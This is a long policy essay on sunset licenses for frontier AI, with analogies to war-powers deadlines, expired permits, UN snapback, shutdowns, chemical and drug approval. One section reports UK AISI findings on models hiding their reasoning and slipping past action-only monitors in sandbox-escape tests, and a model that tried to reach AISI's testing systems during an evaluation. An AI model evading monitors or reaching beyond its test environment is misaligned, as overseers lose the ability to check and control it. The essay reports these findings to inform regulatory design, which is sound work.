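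CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. New evidence about surveillance was not the immediate cause. A commission could likewise let an AI license lapse for a reason unrelated to the AI, such as a quarrel over who should chair the commission.

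The fall-back was also mild. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until March 17, 2027, so lawmakers who refused an extension in June gave up little for nine months. Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts that people in this position will hold out for better terms, and Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, told Sledge in November that real reform had never felt so close. One episode can't confirm the model, since the dispute over Pulte might have blocked renewal even if a lapse would have ended collection that night.

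*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a later plan by the program's supporters to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill, so that lawmakers could reject the renewal only by voting against the whole bill. A developer could do something similar by putting a new training run and its existing hospital services under one license. Separate licenses would let the authority refuse the training run without cutting off the hospitals.

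### What the evidence for an AI renewal would look like

Even an authority willing to refuse renewals needs a way to tell which ones to refuse. An engineer can measure the thickness of a pipe in a nuclear plant without changing how the pipe behaves, but an AI model might behave differently when it is tested. Someone reviewing an AI license would rely on tests before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how each of these could become less reliable as models improve.

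The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what it shows. In tests that told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

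This makes a clean test result less reassuring, though it does not show that a particular model is hiding something dangerous. Other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

Models can also cheat on the tests. In one case, UK AISI accidentally set up an unsolvable cyber evaluation, and the model tried to reach AISI's testing systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. This set off a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its detector may miss some attempts. A renewal file with no recorded cheating could therefore mean that the model did not cheat or that nobody noticed.

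### Who has to prove what

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%. Now suppose that models get better at hiding, and the test flags only 30 of the dangerous ones but still flags 90 safe ones. Of the 880 models with a clean result, 70 are now dangerous, or 8%. A clean result therefore lowers the estimated risk from 10% to only 8%, instead of to 2.4%.

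If the authority must renew unless it can show that a model is probably dangerous, a model with a clean result gets its renewal whether the test is good or poor. If the developer must show that the risk is below 5%, a clean result is enough only with the good test. As monitoring gets worse, the outcome depends more on who bears the burden of proof, and a default-off rule that puts it on the authority could renew nearly every license.

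The burden of proof also affects what evidence the authority sees. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to hand over its internal data, because gaps count against it, whereas gaps help the developer if the government has to prove danger. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show how much of the relevant evidence a company may control. In nuclear renewals, the plant's owner has the burden of giving the NRC reasonable assurance that it can manage the plant's aging equipment.

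Putting the burden of proof on AI developers would be demanding at present, since even an honest laboratory may be unable to prove that its model isn't hiding anything. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure AI safety. Until those exist, an authority could ask for things a developer can demonstrate, such as keeping the model's reasoning readable and giving outside testers full access to it. This would fit the argument in *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI.

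Whether commissioners can keep a strict burden of proof also depends on what happens when they refuse a license. If no developer can meet the standard, commissioners can hold to it more easily when a refusal blocks only the next model and leaves existing models in use.

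## Whether a deadline stops the activity

If the commissioners refuse a renewal, or split two to two until the license runs out, the work stops only if the expiry date has legal force and someone acts on it. Legislators and diplomats have written several rules under which an activity should end unless somebody votes to continue it. Some of these rules worked, but others let the activity continue for months or even decades past the deadline.

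### The sixty-day limit on unauthorized wars

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its consent. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains how its time limit works. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then stop using them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the fighting, with up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely. If Congress deadlocks, the war is supposed to end without a vote against it.

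The War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline did not stop American operations in Libya in 2011. The United States began air strikes there on March 19 as part of an international campaign, and American aircraft were still taking part when the deadline passed on May 20. The Obama administration argued that it did not need congressional approval because, as CBS News puts it, the operations did not rise to the level of "hostilities", a word the resolution leaves undefined. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the mission was limited, American troops faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the force used was modest. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed, but the president preferred the reading that let the campaign continue.

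The House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 on June 24 against authorizing the operation. The same day, it rejected a bill to restrict the operation's funding, 238 to 180. Under the resolution, the second vote should have been unnecessary, because an unauthorized war should already have ended. The campaign continued until the end of October.

The war with Iran tested the limit on a much larger conflict. The United States and Israel began bombing on February 28, 2026, and President Trump reported this to Congress on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. A ceasefire had begun on April 7. The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire meant the clock "pauses or stops". On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", although the navy was still blockading Iran's oil exports. *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran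 war doesn't apply* (Jalonick, Groves and Kim, 2026) reports that Congress had left town for a week on April 30, after the Senate rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war.

Anderson calls the administration's reasoning the "intermittent hostilities" argument. Under this argument, the 60-day clock stops when the shooting stops, and if the shooting resumes, the president files a new report and gets another 60 days. Earlier presidents used the argument mainly for clashes they could plausibly call separate, such as President Biden's strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. It fits a ceasefire in the middle of a war less well, because the resolution also applies when hostilities are clearly imminent, even if nobody has fired a shot. In fact, American forces disabled an Iranian-flagged ship on April 19, and in early May Iranian forces reportedly attacked American ones more than ten times in two days.

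Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* also rejects the argument, and *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, treats the blockade itself as hostilities. Senator Blumenthal, a co-author of the 2023 licensing framework for AI, said that there was "no pause button in the Constitution". *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that federal watchdogs began a legally required review on June 3 that acknowledged the conflict had lasted more than 60 days, while officials still maintained that hostilities were over.

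The fighting resumed on July 7. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the administration saw the president's July 10 letter as opening a new 60-day window. That window closed in early September. The war was still under way on September 24, when the Senate rejected another resolution against it, according to *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* (Scripps News, 2026).

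### Why nobody enforced the limit

Once a president claims that the 60-day clock isn't running, someone else has to contest the claim. Anderson explains that judges have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the limit without ever ruling on whether a president broke it, often because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue over an injury to the whole institution. Soldiers sent to the war probably can sue, but they risk their careers, and the military can end the case by reassigning them.

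On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a resolution, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to withdraw from the Iran war. It was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution since the War Powers Resolution became law (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). It was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature, and its enforceability is a perennial topic of debate, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026). The doubt comes from *INS v. Chadha*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot change people's legal rights or duties without presenting its decision to the president. A joint resolution would avoid that problem, but Trump could veto it.

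The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was designed to let a majority of either chamber of Congress end a war by refusing to authorize it. In practice, wars continue by default, and ending one against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

Anderson thinks the limit still has some effect. Presidents adjust their operations so they can claim to comply, and the deadline gives members of the president's own party a neutral reason to rebel. On April 30, Republican Senator Susan Collins voted to halt the war for the first time, saying that the deadline was "not a suggestion, it is a requirement". Other Republicans gave the deadline less weight. According to PBS News' *Senate Republicans again reject resolution to rein in Trump's Iran war*, Senator John Kennedy said Congress wasn't going to announce that "it's one second past 60 days, everybody come home".

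Support in the Senate rose from 47 votes on April 30 to 50 in June, which fits Anderson's view, though the war was also expensive and unpopular by then. But political pressure didn't stop the president from ordering new strikes two weeks after the June vote.

An AI company doesn't command an army and can't tell prosecutors how to read the law, so in those respects a license is easier to enforce than the War Powers Resolution. Developers could still copy the argument about intermittent hostilities. A laboratory whose training license lapsed on Friday might save a checkpoint, wait until Monday and train the model further on a smaller set of examples, calling this fine-tuning and arguing that the licensed training run had ended. The Resolution's record applies more directly to a government-run frontier project, because the executive branch would then be interpreting the limit on its own work.

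### Licenses that outlive their expiry date

The deadline on an ordinary federal license may not stop the activity, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets general rules for how US agencies make decisions, can keep the license in force past that date. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), if the holder has made a "timely and sufficient" application for renewal, a license for a continuing activity "does not expire until the application has been finally determined" by the agency. Lawyers call this deemed continuation. Its purpose is to keep a business that filed on time from having to close because an official is slow.

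Deemed continuation would undo nearly everything a sunset license is meant to do. If the laboratory applies for renewal on time and the four commissioners split two to two, they haven't finally determined the application, so the old license stays in force and training continues. Ending the work then takes three votes to refuse renewal, just as a stop order takes three votes to issue. Deemed continuation also removes the T + L cap that an expiring license puts on the longest wait.

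Chips that need a fresh license would not help either. If the law treats the developer's license as current, there is no legal ground for stopping the computer that signs the chip licenses.

Under the Clean Water Act, a permit to discharge waste into a river or the sea can run for at most five years, but an expired permit can stay in force for more than 20 years if its holder has applied for a new one. The permit for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts expired in April 1996 but continued because the plant's owner had applied for a replacement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued that replacement in January 2020, eight months after the reactor closed for good. Merrimack Station, a coal plant in New Hampshire, discharged heated water for nearly 23 years on a permit that expired in 1997.

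These two are extreme, but expired permits are common. The United States has well over 6,000 major dischargers, and roughly a fifth of them have operated on expired permits for much of the past quarter-century. States issue most of the permits, and their own laws usually allow expired permits to continue similarly. Nuclear licenses can continue too. Unit 2 at Indian Point, near New York City, ran for five years after its original license expired in 2013 while regulators considered the renewal.

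A continued permit still binds its holder, so these plants had to meet their old conditions, which for Merrimack Station dated from 1992. A power plant changes little in a decade, but AI capabilities are doubling every few months on METR's measure. Conditions written for last year's models might be badly out of date after a single missed renewal.

Deemed continuation can also encourage a developer to delay. A developer facing a hard deadline has a reason to answer the reviewers' questions quickly. But if its old license continues until the authority decides, and it expects the new one to be stricter, it does better by sending thousands of pages and contesting every request.

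### Switching off deemed continuation

Congress can exempt AI licenses from the rule in section 558(c), but it must do so clearly. Under section 559 of the same title, a later statute changes the Administrative Procedure Act's rules only "to the extent that it does so expressly". A bill providing only that "a license expires after twelve months" would probably not be enough, because nearly every license that section 558(c) protects has a fixed term.

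The Supreme Court went further in 1957, in *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad*. Congress had limited a shipping company's temporary operating authority to 180 days. The company applied for a permanent license before the 180 days ended, and the Court allowed the temporary authority to continue until the agency decided on the application. So even a maximum term set by Congress might not end a license while an application is pending.

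Congress doesn't need particular wording to override the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Marcello v. Bonds*, a 1955 deportation case, the Court accepted that Congress had replaced the act's hearing rules because it had laid down a different procedure in detail. But a laboratory with billions of dollars at stake would litigate any ambiguity, and might keep training in the meantime. A drafter could avoid the dispute with one sentence saying that section 558(c) does not apply and that the license ends on its stated date whether or not an application is pending.

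Legislators might prefer a partial exemption. They could let an expiring license continue for models that customers already use but not for new training, which would produce a freeze instead of a full stop. Or they could cap the continuation at a period such as 30 days, which would add at most 30 days to the waits in the timing model. The authority could also narrow the protection without a new law. Because an application must be timely and sufficient under the authority's own rules, those rules could require developers to file months ahead and include full test results. But the authority would still have to rule that an application was insufficient, and a divided commission might not be able to agree on that either.

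The same section affects the emergency power to suspend a license mid-term. An agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply before it begins to suspend or revoke a license, except when the violation is willful or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A dangerous model would probably qualify for the safety exception, but a statute that explicitly mentioned AI suspensions would reduce the room for dispute.

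### How the sanctions on Iran came back

A reversed default took effect in September 2025 in the United Nations Security Council, which often deadlocks. A Council decision on a matter like sanctions needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. When Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program, Western governments were willing to lift UN sanctions only if they could restore them should Iran break the deal. Under the ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed the return of sanctions.

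Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015, solved the problem by having the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on restoring sanctions. Any state in the nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. If the Council did not adopt a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto could block that resolution, but no one could veto the return of the sanctions because it required no vote. Diplomats call this mechanism snapback.

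Britain, France and Germany sent their notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19 the Council voted on whether to continue the relief, with four members in favor, nine against and two abstaining. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got only four votes. The sanctions, including an arms embargo and a ban on enriching uranium, returned on the night of September 27. Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed the September 19 resolution even if it had received nine votes. Restoring the sanctions therefore required the support of only one permanent member, whereas an ordinary resolution to impose them would have required that none of the five object.

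Iran, Russia and China reject the result. They argue that the three European states' notice had no legal effect because those states had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped steps in its dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had built up a stockpile of enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 had ended on its original date, and the sanctions with it. The European Union and Britain had already reinstated their own versions of the sanctions. The reversal therefore worked under Council procedure, and many governments acted on it, but two permanent members, Russia and China, did not consider themselves bound.

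An earlier attempt to trigger snapback under the same resolution had failed. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed this, and the Council's president took no action on the notice. The United States declared the sanctions restored a month later, but almost no other government applied them. The automatic part of the mechanism was equally strict both times, but in 2020 other governments didn't accept that the United States was still entitled to trigger it.

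Snapback isn't quite a sunset license, because the relief continued until somebody complained. An AI statute could combine the two. Any one of the four commissioners could file a notice of danger, and the developer's license would end 30 days later unless three members voted to keep it. This would cut the annual license's longest wait from 14 months to 30 days plus the time it took one commissioner to become concerned. The drawback is that a single stubborn member could force a vote every month, and the license would end unless all three other members voted to keep it. Limiting each member to one notice a year, unless new evidence appeared, would curb this.

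### When the money runs out

Congress funds many federal agencies for a year at a time. If it passes no new funding law, their work is supposed to stop. The Antideficiency Act makes it an offense for officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. It also forbids them to accept unpaid work except in "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property".

For most of the act's history, agencies kept operating through short funding gaps because they assumed Congress didn't want them to close. In 1980, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised that the act, read literally, required agencies without money to shut down. His stricter reading led agencies to obey a rule they had been ignoring, although Congress had not changed the text.

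The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days, at that time the longest ever. Agencies sent hundreds of thousands of employees home. Hundreds of thousands more, including air traffic controllers and border guards, kept working without pay under the exception for emergencies. The exception prevented much worse disruption, but as controllers stopped turning up, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to cut flights at forty major airports.

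Exceptions also let officials decide how much activity to stop. Each agency writes its own plan for whom to keep at work, under guidance from the White House budget office. When soldiers were about to miss a paycheck in October 2025, the administration paid them from money meant for military research, and critics questioned whether that was legal. An AI developer would also be tempted to interpret exceptions broadly. It might argue that the agents that patch its software protect property and so must keep running, even if the same agents also help write its next model. If the authority approves a list of essential systems before the license lapses, the developer can't decide for itself afterward which systems are essential.

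A shutdown can also halt an industry that no one meant to stop. The Food and Drug Administration could not accept new drug applications that required a fee while its funding had lapsed. Companies could still sell shares to the public, because a registration for a share sale legally takes effect 20 days after filing unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) intervenes. Companies normally waive this rule so that SEC staff can review the documents first. With most of the staff at home, several companies, including the travel-software firm Navan, dropped the waiver and let the 20 days run. The lapse in funding affected the two activities differently because the drug rule required a positive permission, while the share rule was notice-and-wait.

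An AI licensing office with no money would be in the same position as the drug regulator. If five developers had held 30-day licenses in October 2025, all five licenses would have expired during the 43-day shutdown. If they had held annual licenses with random expiry dates, each developer would have had a 12% chance of losing its license during the shutdown, and there would have been a 47% chance that at least one of the five did. The emergency exception probably wouldn't cover renewals, since a pause in training rarely threatens life or property. It might cover the officials who enforce the stop, who would then keep working while the staff who process renewals were sent home.

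Deemed continuation protects license holders against this accident, so a statute that removes it needs some other protection. One option is to fund the agency through fees that it can spend without a new appropriation. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which depends mostly on application fees, kept processing most cases during the shutdown. The Food and Drug Administration also charges fees, but it could not collect new ones until Congress passed a funding law. Another option is to allow a single extension of up to 45 days, only when funding has lapsed. That would have covered the 2025 shutdown, but it would also have let dangerous work continue for six more weeks.

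### Who settles the argument, and when

The deadlines that stopped the activity left little room for interpretation. It is easy to check whether a funding law is in force or whether 30 days have passed since a notice. Resolution 2231 required only that the complaining state *believe* there had been a significant breach, so Iran couldn't stop the countdown by denying one. The limit in the War Powers Resolution, by contrast, depends entirely on the meaning of "hostilities".

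A deadline also works better when someone other than the regulated party enforces it. Banks, ports and foreign governments could apply the sanctions whether or not Iran accepted them, whereas the president would have had to enforce the 60-day limit against himself. Government shutdowns are a partial exception. The executive branch interprets the Antideficiency Act itself and has still obeyed it fairly strictly since 1980, but Congress controls the money, which limits how generously the executive can read the Act. This obedience is also unstable, because a later attorney general could relax the reading as easily as Civiletti tightened it in 1980.

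One advantage of a sunset license is that its expiry date is hard to dispute. Developers and officials would instead argue about what the license covers, such as whether fine-tuning that starts on Monday is part of Friday's training run. A statute could settle much of this by counting every computing operation used on the same model, including for later updates, and by leaving borderline cases to an official who can decide them without a commission vote.

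The statute should also say whether work may continue during a legal dispute. In Libya and in Iran, the fighting went on while lawyers debated what counted as hostilities, so the president lost nothing by prolonging the debate. If training must stay stopped during an appeal unless a court orders otherwise, developers gain nothing by delay, and those with a good case have a strong reason to want a quick ruling.

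## What it costs when approvals stall

A license with an indisputable end date also stops harmless work whenever the authority is slow, divided or short of money. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from industrial chemicals, because the United States reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016 and published figures from before and after the change.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

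Under the notice-and-wait rule in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and could begin production if the agency took no action in that time. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices and "dropped" the other 80% from review. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, told a Senate committee that staff had sometimes taken a quick look and felt confident, but at other times they did not know enough to be sure and the 90 days ran out (*Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, 2026).

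EPA seldom intervened. Its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 notices since 1979. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, in which a company accepts limits on how it makes or uses a chemical, and companies facing such action withdrew another 2,082 notices. Together, these cases account for fewer than one in ten notices.

An amendment that took effect on June 22, 2016 reversed the default by requiring EPA to reach a finding on every new chemical before it can go to market. If EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, according to its *Day 90 Report* (2016), but it must still make a decision, and the company has to wait for it.

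EPA has missed most of those deadlines. GAO (2023), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically met the deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), an industry tracker, reports that on May 28, 2026, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the whole queue, including exemption requests, at 571 on June 1, barely down from 584 in January.

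Companies cause part of the wait. For 136 of the 427 notices pending on April 1, 2025, EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. But EPA had completed only 72 notices in the previous six months. At that pace, it would need about three years to clear the queue, even if no new notices arrived.

EPA had a queue under the old rule too. It had 334 notices on hand the day the law changed, and for 199 of them the company had already agreed to suspend the 90-day clock. Companies presumably agreed because EPA could otherwise have restricted the chemical before the 90 days ran out.

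A long wait rarely ends in a refusal. The table gives EPA's figures for selected fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Cases completed | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Blocked | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 |
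| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 |

From June 2016 to April 2025, the agency blocked only 23 chemicals, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders. Companies withdrew 466 notices over the same period, about a fifth of all completed cases, and some of those withdrawals may effectively have been refusals.

### What slowed the reviews

Reversing the default directly slowed the reviews, because EPA had been settling four-fifths of the cases by taking no action. Once every chemical needed a finding, the agency's workload rose about fivefold by its own estimate.

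But Congress changed the safety standard on the same day. EPA now had to consider unintended but reasonably foreseeable uses, and risks to people who were especially exposed or susceptible. A lack of information also became a sufficient reason to restrict a chemical, in cases the agency would previously have dropped. Because both changes arrived together, the totals cannot show how much of the delay each caused.

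Freedhoff mainly blames a shortage of money and people. Early in the Biden administration the program had about half the resources it needed, and the part of the office that runs TSCA has since lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff. The EPA Office of Inspector General also found too few staff to meet the deadlines. Engler (2026), speaking for an industry coalition in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler*, instead blamed EPA's reading of the law. Engler said the agency restricts any chemical with more than a low hazard, even when its own worst-case assumptions show no risk. Engler also argued that more money had not helped, because the number of decisions hardly changed after Congress raised the budget in fiscal 2023.

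EPA's figures partly support both of them. Excluding withdrawals, decisions rose from 106 in fiscal 2023 to 182 in 2024, which is roughly what one would expect if new staff took a year to train. But from 2019 to 2023, the share of decisions that imposed no restrictions fell from 77% to 19%, and completed cases fell from 402 to 145, although neither the statute nor the default changed.

Better management can also speed up approvals without changing the default. EPA (2025) credits process changes with raising its risk assessments of low-volume chemicals from 15 a month to 53. In January 2025, GAO was still urging the program to measure its performance systematically.

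The reversal therefore explains some of the slowness, but its clearest effect was to change who is harmed by a late review. Before 2016, a chemical could reach the market unexamined if its review ran late, whereas now the delay keeps it off the market, whether or not it is dangerous.

The number of standard notices companies file for new chemicals also fell, from 589 in fiscal 2015 to 167 in 2024. Engler sees this as lost innovation, and describes a client that went into liquidation before EPA finished a review lasting several years. Manufacturing Dive reports that 16 of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed said delays had affected their business. But the sharpest fall, from 371 notices to 178, came in fiscal 2019, more than two years after the default changed. EPA had just raised its fee for most notices from $2,500 to $16,000, and some companies probably hurried to file before the increase.

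A stall also protects whatever is already in use. Most chemicals on the US market when TSCA passed never had a safety review, as Freedhoff points out, while a safer replacement may wait years for one. A freeze on frontier AI would have the same drawback if the model awaiting approval were safer than the one in service.

### Proposals to bring back approval by silence

Industry groups want deadlines to bind EPA again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on Reforms to TSCA*, suggests that Congress consider "deemed approvals where the Agency fails to act". Borst (2026) reported in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that a House draft from January 2026 would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time.

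A Senate draft of a chemicals bill, discussed in March, left the length of each review blank and did not make clear what would happen if the time ran out without a decision. Freedhoff warned that chemicals might then go on sale automatically, as they could before 2016. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* found no such route in the draft, apart from a fast track for limited uses. Since specialists can disagree on this point, the drafters of an AI license should state what happens when a regulator misses its deadline.

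Congress has not passed either draft. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that it did extend EPA's power to charge fees for reviews, which was due to expire on September 30. In November, Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought a longer renewal of the fees was still possible before the new Congress but expected no substantive changes to the law. The fee power is itself a sunset provision, and if Congress let it lapse, EPA would have less money for reviews that companies must have.

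### Europe's unwritten ban on new crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law banned them. A company applied to one member state, whose regulator assessed the crop. If another state objected, the European Commission drafted a decision and the national governments voted on it, with larger countries holding more votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing the crops. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, enough to keep any proposal from reaching the 62 it needed.

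The governments' opposition should not have been enough to block an approval, because the law directed the Commission to adopt its own proposal if they failed to act within three months. But the Commission was reluctant to overrule governments on a subject that alarmed many voters, so it largely stopped moving applications forward. The three-month period never began for the stalled applications, so the default did not apply to them.

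The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. American farm groups put their lost corn sales at about $300 million a year. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003. It also found "undue delay", which trade rules forbid, in 24 of the 27 applications it examined.

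The panel objected to the EU's failure to decide on applications. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval in the first place. It reasoned that a regulator unsure of the science could still refuse an application or grant a conditional or time-limited approval.

Approvals had become possible again more than two years before the ruling. The EU's new labeling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the Commission approved a type of sweet corn after the governments again failed to agree. The five governments had won a change in general policy by stalling approvals of individual crops. A government with a veto over AI licenses could do the same, for instance by holding up every renewal until its own laboratories got more chips.

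### Embryo research under expiring licenses

Britain has licensed research on human embryos since 1991 without a comparable stall, even though each research license expires after at most three years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a license. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority can grant a research license only if the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose the law allows.

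The authority has also kept up with new techniques. In 2004 it gave scientists in Newcastle a one-year license to create cloned embryos for research. In 2016 it renewed the license of Kathy Niakan's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and added permission to edit embryos' genes.

The record has been steady partly because Parliament settled the most divisive question itself. The act bans keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days of development, so the authority does not have to reopen that argument at every renewal. A small committee makes the decisions and usually oversees a few dozen projects at most. Scientists also had good reason to accept licensing, because the likely alternative was a ban. In 1985 a bill that would have stopped most embryo research won an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66.

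If a renewal is late, the authority can issue special directions that let the work continue. This gives researchers much of the protection of deemed continuation, but the permission still expires if no official issues them.

Frontier AI would be harder to license this way because nobody has a test for whether a model is deceptive that is as simple as counting 14 days on a calendar. Embryo research also cannot escape a laboratory and spread, so the British record is much better evidence about avoiding stalls than about preventing catastrophes.

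### When stopping is the better default

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how harmful the opposite mistake would be. Suppose the four-member commission is deadlocked, and let p be the probability that the work is seriously dangerous. A stop costs C if the work was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Letting the work continue causes harm D if it was dangerous, so the expected cost is pD. Stopping is the better default when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

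p > C/(C + D)

If C is 1 and D is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A commission that thought the chance of serious danger was 5% should then want a deadlock to stop the work, even though the work is probably harmless.

The relevant probability is the chance that the model is dangerous given that the commission has failed to decide, and that chance depends on why it failed. The chance may be well above 2% if two members have read alarming test results and the other two distrust the tests. But if the commission can't decide because two seats are empty, its failure is not evidence about the model. A statute could therefore end the license after a split vote but allow a short extension when the commission lacks a quorum.

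A needless stop also costs more the longer it lasts. If each month costs 1 and D stays at 50, the threshold is 2% for a one-month stall, 19% for a one-year stall, and 57% for a stall as long as Europe's, which lasted about 67 months. A default-off rule is therefore much easier to justify if the authority reliably resolves deadlocks within weeks.

The formula also assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If stopping prevented only a fifth of it, perhaps because a rival abroad would build the same model anyway, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%.

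People disagree about C because they disagree about what AI will do. Someone who expects the next model to speed up medical research will count the patients who would have been cured sooner, as well as investors' losses. A needless stop might also delay a defense against some other catastrophe. But someone who expects modest progress may think C is small if existing models stay in use and the pause lasts a month.

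Estimates of D vary even more. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless month-long halt costs $10 billion. An accident that just met the FRONTIER Act's figure of $1 billion in property damage would justify a default stop only if its probability were above 91%. For a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 0.1%. If D includes human extinction, the threshold depends on the value assigned to humanity's future and can be arbitrarily close to zero. The formula would then justify stopping almost anything that could conceivably lead to extinction. Few people would accept that result without some limit on the use of very small probabilities.

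### The drug-approval comparison

Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades. *Certified Safe* recounts that under a 1938 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug. If it did not, the company could sell the drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale.

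Reviews then became so slow that critics blamed the FDA for deaths among patients waiting for new treatments. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target dates for its reviews. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, even though no drug went on sale just because the FDA missed a target. This suggests that an authority with enough money can reduce stalls without going back to approval by silence.

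Target dates may create problems of their own. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an AI authority might also approve things just before a license expires that it would have questioned with another month.

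Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the comparison directly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation they mean a rule that requires a minimum of experiments and makes the government's permission depend at least partly on the results. They found several ways in which frontier AI fits this model badly:

- A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep updating AI models and customers adapt them or connect them to other software. It is therefore hard to define what the regulator has approved.
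- A drug trial measures known kinds of harm in a known group of patients. With AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely each one is.
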